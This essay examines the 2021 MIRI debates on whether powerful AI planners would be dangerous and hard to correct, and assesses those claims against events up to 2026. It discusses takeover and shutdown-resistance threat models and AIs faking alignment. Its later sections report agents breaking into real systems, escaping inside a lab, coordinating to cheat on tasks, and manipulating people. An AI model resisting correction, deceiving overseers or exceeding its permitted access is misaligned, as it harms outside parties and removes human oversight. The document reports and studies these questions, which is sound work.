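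This is why Yudkowsky thought the danger came from planning, not from any desire to act. He asked readers to imagine a mindless time machine that always gives whatever output will lead to the most paperclips. It would be as dangerous as an AI that wanted paperclips, because the same actions produce paperclips in both cases.

Soares noted that many readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and carrying it out. That difference is useful if people can understand the plan well enough to reject a bad one, but much less so if the plan is a long list of DNA sequences. Yudkowsky saw no obvious gain in safety from having a person retype such a list before sending it to a laboratory.

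Ngo also asked whether training could get a planner to spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought the 1% would be lethal in a planner able to design nanosystems.

The claim that the plan itself is dangerous confused Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, who first took it to mean that any plan for building nanosystems would be dangerous, whoever wrote it. He thought this was obviously false if the planner had good motives. Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the question with Soares in November 2021, in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Soares agreed that most of the problem would be solved if someone had a powerful system that only produced plans for reaching a given goal and left people able to correct it. He said the hard part was aiming the system.

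Shah came to interpret the original claim as meaning that reading the plan would not make people safer, because a misaligned superintelligence would choose a plan that convinced them. This version is easier to defend, and it makes the argument depend less on the nature of planning and more on what goals training produces.

### Soares's laser and the problem of correction

On 12 September Soares wrote notes on why a powerful planner would be hard to correct. He began with plans whose steps work against each other, such as trading five oranges for two apples and then trading the two apples for four oranges, which loses one orange and gains nothing. A plan that avoids such losses behaves as if it came from someone with consistent preferences, and Soares thought this was true of any plan whose many steps work well together. Yudkowsky had compared this coherence to a laser, in which all the photons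 point the same way. Mathematicians have proved several theorems that link coherent choices to consistent preferences, but these theorems don't determine what the preferences are, so a perfectly coherent plan can still have a terrible goal.

Soares then extended the comparison by saying that a laser that has to hit a small, distant target in all sorts of conditions needs some way to refocus when it meets fog and to change direction when it meets a mirror. People who shut an AI down are like the fog, and people who change its goals are like the mirror. Its makers want it to get around every obstacle except the ones they put in its way. Soares thought this was very unnatural to ask for, because a system that gets better at overcoming obstacles will by default get better at overcoming its makers too, so corrigibility would have to be a deliberate exception.

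Yudkowsky called this a good analogy and said MIRI's experience supported it. At workshops, people had spent days trying to describe a system that would let its operators shut it down but would not steer them into doing so, and every proposal had failed. Soares told Shah that MIRI had hoped to show that the conflict was superficial. These failures are evidence that the problem is hard, though they do not prove that it has no solution.

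The orange example supports the laser argument less well than it seems to. A trader who gives up an orange for nothing has made a mistake by their own standards, but accepting correction is a mistake for an AI only if it already has some other goal that the correction would interfere with.

Shah suggested a design in which an AI is unsure what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence about it. Such a system can be fully coherent and still ask questions and avoid irreversible actions while it is unsure. Yudkowsky replied that it would listen to people only until it thought it had learned enough, and that if its starting assumptions were wrong, it would then pursue the wrong thing and ignore their objections. Shah agreed that it would not let people shut it down at that stage. He maintained a narrower claim, which the others accepted, that a coherent AI can have the goal of learning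 what is good. Soares and Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to give an AI that goal.

### Whether Yudkowsky trusted one abstraction too much

Near the end of the 8 September session, Ngo said that Yudkowsky was trusting the very abstract idea of consequentialism too much, as he had in 2008 with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, becomes better at improving it, and so on. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo might feel this way because he had not grasped the abstraction. This is a weak reply because anyone could use it to defend a bad abstraction.

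Yudkowsky gave a better answer in mid-September, in his second dialogue with Ngo. He said his argument about self-improvement was correct but about the wrong subject, because developers had first found a more boring route to rapid progress, which was to use far more computing power. He compared himself to someone who worries about how a company's app will handle a million users when the company is about to fail because it cannot hire enough programmers.

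Ngo did not think this helped much. He argued that to conclude that consequentialism will lead to extinction, people also have to assume that nothing else will matter more first, and a surprise as big as deep learning should make them less sure of that. Yudkowsky replied that he already allowed for surprises when he talked about "miracles". When Ngo pressed him for a number, Yudkowsky put the chance that a miracle would save humanity at less than 10%, largely because he thought people were not prepared to take advantage of one. He acknowledged that Ngo might not consider the same things miracles.

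Ngo then asked what successful new predictions had come from expected utility theory, the mathematics of choosing by how likely and how desirable each outcome is. Yudkowsky's idea of coherence rests on this theory. Yudkowsky replied that it predicts that people want some things more than others and act in ways they expect will get them those things. Ngo objected that everyone already knew this. He later explained that he wanted new predictions so he could tell a precise concept from an evocative metaphor.

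In the same later exchange, Yudkowsky compared the theory to calculus, which nobody tests by whether it leads to the discovery of a planet. He said the proper question was how people know that real systems will end up close to the abstraction. That seems right, but it leaves his case with little evidence. By his own count, there were only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and humans, and neither came from gradient descent.

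Yudkowsky also objected to the idea that he was devoted to a single concept. He said he had talked about consequentialism so much because other people kept getting stuck on it, and he asked readers not to call anything in the debate his "main" argument.

### How Shah and Alexander judged the debate

In his *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah (2022) strongly agreed that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning and that people will eventually build AI that produces such plans. He was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky, partly because he thought imperfect safeguards could raise the level of intelligence at which AI becomes deadly. For example, if people carry out an AI's plans themselves, a plan can cause extinction only if it is complicated enough that they do not realise where it leads. These safeguards might work long enough for someone to use AI to end the danger. Shah also thought AI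 might have good enough goals without much alignment work, and he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects.

He wished the debate had spent more time on whether fairly safe AI could improve alignment research. In his own discussion with Yudkowsky, he suggested that AI assistants could label the parts of a neural network in terms people understand, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make it behave badly. Yudkowsky said this kind of work had always been part of the plan and would not be enough. He thought it might give people better evidence that a system was planning to kill them, but they would still not know how to build one that wasn't.

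Shah's deeper complaint was about Yudkowsky's confidence. He could usually accept each of Yudkowsky's points as a reason why safety was not guaranteed, but not as a reason to expect almost certain death. He wondered whether Yudkowsky assumed that anything without a watertight argument for its safety would go as badly as possible, though he called this thought uncharitable. The two discussed this using rockets as an analogy. Yudkowsky said that when engineers misjudge a rocket, it does not come back in better condition than they expected, because the forces are so large compared with the strength of the materials that most surprises are bad.

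This is a good reason to expect early attempts at alignment to fail. But rocket engineers learn from their explosions, so the difficulty of alignment depends largely on whether researchers can learn enough from AI systems too weak to kill anyone. Shah suggested that this might be the real disagreement. Yudkowsky replied that early failures do teach people something, but often only that a problem is harder than they had hoped.

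The blogger Scott Alexander initially had some sympathy for Ngo's side. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that he had once been convinced people could rely on "tool" AIs, which do one thing very well and have no goals of their own, but that Yudkowsky had changed his mind. He imagined a perfect version of GPT-3 that, when asked to complete a paper that solves alignment, writes the correct paper. It could also complete a story about what a malevolent superintelligence would do in our present situation, so it must contain an accurate model of such a superintelligence. If acting on that model would earn more reward, further training might accidentally connect the model to the system's output.

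The thought experiment makes it easier to see how a tool could turn into an agent, but it does not show how often training would cause this. Alexander felt convinced that it could happen by accident but could not say whether the chance was 50% or 99%. When he asked Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky offered a rule of thumb that a plan that seems 99% likely to work has perhaps a 50% chance in real life, and a plan that an optimist rates at 60% has less than a 1% chance.

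### What they agreed on and where they stayed apart

By the end, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their tone suggested. Both thought that a powerful, general consequentialist with the wrong goals would be extremely dangerous, and that much weaker systems could beat people at many tasks without being able to take over the world. Ngo recalled that whenever he took Yudkowsky to be saying that safe designs were impossible, Yudkowsky would answer that they were possible but really hard. Yudkowsky added that people would have to get them right on the first try, because a failed attempt would kill them.

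Ngo and Yudkowsky still disagreed about what would come between systems like GPT-3 and systems capable of ending the world. Soares thought much of Ngo's hope lay in a long "half-capable" period, when people could practise alignment on useful AI and perhaps save the world with it. Yudkowsky mostly expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AI that could destroy the world. He would have been "very pleasantly surprised" by five years in which people used AI to increase world economic output dramatically, though he said no single principle ruled this out. He also said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on sale, but in November he softened this to a very tentative guess.

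Ngo finished the debate more worried about AI, mainly because he had become less optimistic about what governments would do. He found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected.

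## What followed, and how the claims of 2021 have fared, 2022–2026

On 1 April 2022, shortly after MIRI published the last of the Conversations, Yudkowsky posted an essay whose title announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, and so was the essay's final answer, which hinted that the whole essay might be a joke. Bensinger explained in a comment that the rest was sincere, and Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed his explanation.

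### From dying with dignity to "shut it all down"

Yudkowsky had already talked about dying with more dignity in the interventions chat. He now defined that dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds adds one unit of dignity. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for about as much as raising it from 10% to 18%. This gives people a reason to keep working even when doubling the chance of survival hardly changes the likely outcome.

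He also warned against planning around a convenient assumption on the grounds that everyone is dead if it is false. He wrote that people who do this rarely stop at one assumption, and that the probabilities multiply. Someone who makes three assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the real one.

In 2021, Yudkowsky had worried that public fear might turn against the only project able to use a miracle. He no longer had that reason to keep quiet. He now wrote that he had spent a while trying not to panic people, that it had not particularly worked, and that there were "no plans left to avoid disrupting". He still thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook would destroy the world about a year later.

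Others at MIRI were less certain of disaster. In a survey Bensinger had run about a year earlier, the five MIRI researchers who replied put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. With so few replies, the figures show only that opinions varied.

In June 2022 Yudkowsky set out his technical case as a numbered list, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Much of it repeats the arguments of 2021, including the example of red and blue cars, but he was more explicit about how little he was asking for. He would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought most of the danger came from having to succeed on the first critical try, and that with unlimited retries people would work out what to do within a hundred years.

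The list also briefly mentions the policy that MIRI later adopted. Yudkowsky wrote that if all the powerful developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software came to "complete severe halts" across the whole Earth. In 2022 he treated such a halt as too unlikely to plan for, but nine months later he was calling for one.

TIME published that call on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. He thought a pause would be better than nothing but did not sign, because he wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his plan, governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, track every GPU sold and cap the computing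 power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap over time because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden data centre, the members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation. Two days later he added that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first.

Yudkowsky still knew of no plan that a six-month delay would save, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. He felt "a tiny flash of hope" when friends told him that people outside the industry, when they first learned of the danger, tended to say that perhaps nobody should build AGI. But in his notes on the article, he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal and that he expected everyone to die.

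### Why MIRI put public persuasion first

MIRI changed its strategy during 2023, and Bourgon, by then its chief executive, explained the change in January 2024. MIRI would work mainly towards an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and talk to the public in support of that aim. It would continue some research at a lower priority. MIRI (2024) wrote in its April newsletter that it had made the change because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments.

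Bourgon said that MIRI had previously placed much more hope in a technical solution, because the obstacles to such an agreement were so obvious. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could build a dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of MIRI's researchers, the median forecast was that AGI was nine years away.

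Meanwhile the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, also warned of the danger, and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a forum in the US Senate, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

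MIRI's leaders had compared two poor options and changed their minds about which was better. Bourgon still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. Soares had reasoned similarly in 2020, when he gave up the 2017 research directions because they would probably be too late. The reversal also suggests that Yudkowsky dismissed politics too quickly in 2021, since MIRI changed its view after about a year of seeing how people responded.

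By 2024 Yudkowsky also had an answer to his earlier question of what a delay would be for. He and Soares had come to believe that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They wanted a halt long enough for scientists to enhance human intelligence, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and for the enhanced people to solve alignment. This is why a pause of a few years would not satisfy them, but their plan also depends on another technology that may be decades away.

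One colleague dissented in the same announcement, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research than to politics in the medium and long term. Over the next one to three years, the colleague expected persuading decision-makers at AI companies to achieve more than regulation, and wanted more experimental work that could support safety standards.

MIRI nevertheless said in its 2024 communications strategy that its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, which it called "the most viable path". Its researchers then worked out the policy in more detail. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they compared possible futures, including light regulation like today's and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects. They found an acceptable level of risk only in the future where governments build an "off switch" for dangerous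 AI development and then halt it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for such a halt, which would last until AI development could go ahead without risks like extinction.

In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft still called catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods". Soares, now MIRI's president, also remains pessimistic. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reported that he sees a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left.

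The political forecasts have had a mixed record. According to MIRI's index of the Conversations, Yudkowsky predicted in late 2021 that governments would not prepare for AI, coordinate around it or otherwise deal with it competently. By autumn 2026 MIRI could point to calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees. It had also compiled statements in which Chinese officials and other prominent figures expressed interest in global governance of AI. But governments have so far not agreed to the halt MIRI wants, and Yudkowsky's pessimism has held up on that narrower point.

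### Karnofsky's case for success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied to the pessimism in March 2023 with the essay "Success without dignity". He argued that people had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of alignment hardly grew and nobody had a surprising new idea. He thought that nobody had given convincing reasons to rule out luck, and that ordinary efforts could improve the odds, but he did not claim that things would probably be fine.

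Karnofsky first considered AI of roughly human ability. The leading models of the time learned mostly by predicting human text, followed by a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a higher score. Karnofsky thought this mixture was fairly favourable, because the models would pick up human concepts and have few chances to score better by deceiving their supervisors.

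Karnofsky then listed some simple precautions that might work. Developers could train AI "watchdogs" to find faults in other AIs, look hard for inputs that make a model misbehave, or train a model partly on what happens inside it. If these worked well enough, safe AIs might greatly outnumber dangerous ones and help people keep it that way. He said that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" up close, and that a bed net full of holes can still prevent malaria.

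Yudkowsky had already answered in *AGI Ruin* that partial safety does not help if one failure kills everyone. The bed net comparison works only if the failures are small or separate enough for people to survive them. Karnofsky made a good case against near-certainty, but he admitted that his story was vague, and he gave little evidence that the precautions would work on systems much more capable than people. He also guessed that training would come to rely more on rewarding outcomes, which would make the situation worse.

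### Bigger language models and MuZero

Karnofsky guessed correctly. The change in training is also relevant to an older disagreement. In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that developers would reach AGI just by scaling up models like GPT-3, and expected something closer to MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and video games without knowing the rules in advance. MuZero learns from its own play, without human games, to predict what will matter in a game, and it searches ahead through possible moves.

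Developers did scale up GPT-style models, but they also added a great deal of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually clear example. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded a language model for correct answers to problems that a computer could check. The model's score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71%. It also began to write out long chains of reasoning and recheck its own steps, although nobody had given it examples to copy at that stage.

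Developers now use reinforcement learning to train agents, which work through a task by using software tools and observing the results. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) described 2025 as the year such agents became able to automate software tasks that last hours.

Yudkowsky was therefore right to expect more than text prediction. But the agents of 2026 still start as networks trained on enormous amounts of human writing, which MuZero was not. This fits Ngo's picture of a gradual path from memorised patterns to general ability at least as well as it fits Yudkowsky's view. Both forecasts were too vague for later events to settle the argument, because neither man said how much reinforcement learning it would take to turn a GPT into something like MuZero.

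### Theorems and an Olympiad gold medal

The outcome is clearer for Ngo's prediction about mathematics. He expected AI to master theorem-proving well before it could take over the world, and in 2026 AI produced several major mathematical results.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *The Decoder* reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In July the mathematician Terence Tao wrote *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, about an example found with Anthropic's model Fable that disproves a long-standing conjecture in algebra for three or more dimensions. He noted that people can check the example very quickly but would be highly unlikely to find it by brute force. In September, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude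 Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents working under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

These results fit Ngo's forecast about the order in which abilities would arrive. They do not refute Yudkowsky, who had conceded that a safe superhuman theorem-prover was plausible but doubted that any theorem would stop other people from building a dangerous AGI. None of the new proofs would do that. Both men were less accurate about how the results would be achieved. Yudkowsky had imagined a network suggesting steps to a separate search program, and Ngo had expected fairly narrow systems to go a long way. Fable is a general-purpose model that also writes software and acts as an agent, so its success at mathematics does not show that people can separate such an ability from more dangerous ones.

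In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for a near-term event on which their forecasts differed. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly as developers scaled up existing methods, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. They chose whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%, as Christiano recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

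In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits. Each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but both men had thought the event unlikely. If Christiano's figure was 8% and Yudkowsky's was 16%, an observer who had considered both views equally likely should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one. That is modest evidence about how suddenly AI improves, and it has almost no bearing on whether people can align it.

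### AI as an alignment researcher

Much of Ngo's hope rested on AI doing most of the alignment work. Yudkowsky scorned this idea in his TIME article, writing that OpenAI intended to "make some future AI do our AI alignment homework". Two studies from August 2026 tested AI on parts of this work.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced all ten of the measurable failures they worked on in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is more than Yudkowsky's scorn would suggest, but the agents had a way to measure their success on each failure.

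In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested models' judgement by asking them to choose between safety research proposals in 92 pairs and comparing their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50% on average, but chance typically moves a score on 92 pairs by about five percentage points, so the best model's lead over guessing was only about twice the typical effect of chance.

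Both studies fit a distinction Yudkowsky drew in 2021 between work that people can check and work that they have to judge. AI can already do useful alignment research when someone has defined the problem and a way to score the answer. Choosing which problem matters is harder, although even the human experts often disagreed. Neither study tested whether an AI could find a way to align a system more capable than its makers, which is the task Yudkowsky had in mind.

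### Agents that went past their limits

Soares used a laser comparison in 2021 to argue that a planner good at getting around obstacles will by default get around the ones its makers put there. In 2026, the behavior of several companies' agents provided some evidence for this.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models saw evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it and carried on with the task. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned and reckless, and found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

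Yudkowsky and two colleagues described worse events elsewhere. By their account, AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and reached the internet, and in July they started hacking other companies. They also reported that groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and that in a separate case an Anthropic model manipulated people. The three writers are campaigning for a halt and chose examples that support their case, but OpenAI and outside investigators have also published accounts of the central incident.

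These cases support the claim that training a system to finish difficult tasks can teach it to treat limits as obstacles. They are weaker evidence for Soares's claim that such a system will resist correction. In Anthropic's four cases, breaking into computers was the assigned task and the testers had given the models false information about where they were, so the models could exceed their limits without any goal of their own. The developers also found out and could respond. In 2021 an anonymous participant told Yudkowsky that an AI's faults would show up early in simpler forms, and these incidents are also a fair example of that.

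### Claims about systems that nobody has built

Yudkowsky's most important claims concern AI far more capable than people, and nobody has run such a system. In his comparison with 2 + 2 = 5, he doubted that an aversion to manipulating people would survive a large increase in ability without retraining, and nobody has seen whether it would. Nobody has attempted a pivotal act either.

His theory also implies that people can learn only a limited amount from good behaviour in the meantime. In *AGI Ruin*, he argued that many problems will not appear while systems are still weak enough to be safe, and that others may return after a first fix seems to have removed them. His example was an AI that tries to deceive its programmers by looking more aligned than it is. If that problem appears at about the average time, around half of the problems will first appear later.

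The argument is coherent, but it makes the theory hard to test, because bad behaviour in 2026 counts in the theory's favour while good behaviour counts only slightly against it. People who find the theory convincing can reasonably say that a well-behaved chatbot doesn't reassure them, but it is also reasonable for sceptics to ask what observation, short of surviving superintelligence, would change Yudkowsky's mind.

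Yudkowsky did allow for one kind of experiment, in which researchers try to produce the later problems early, in systems too weak to do much harm, and practise solving them. He thought this would help only if they predicted all the dangerous problems, managed to reproduce them and found solutions that still worked in much more capable systems. Researchers can make progress on the first two conditions now. They can test the third across the systems they have, but Yudkowsky was worried about the step to a system that could kill them if the solution failed.
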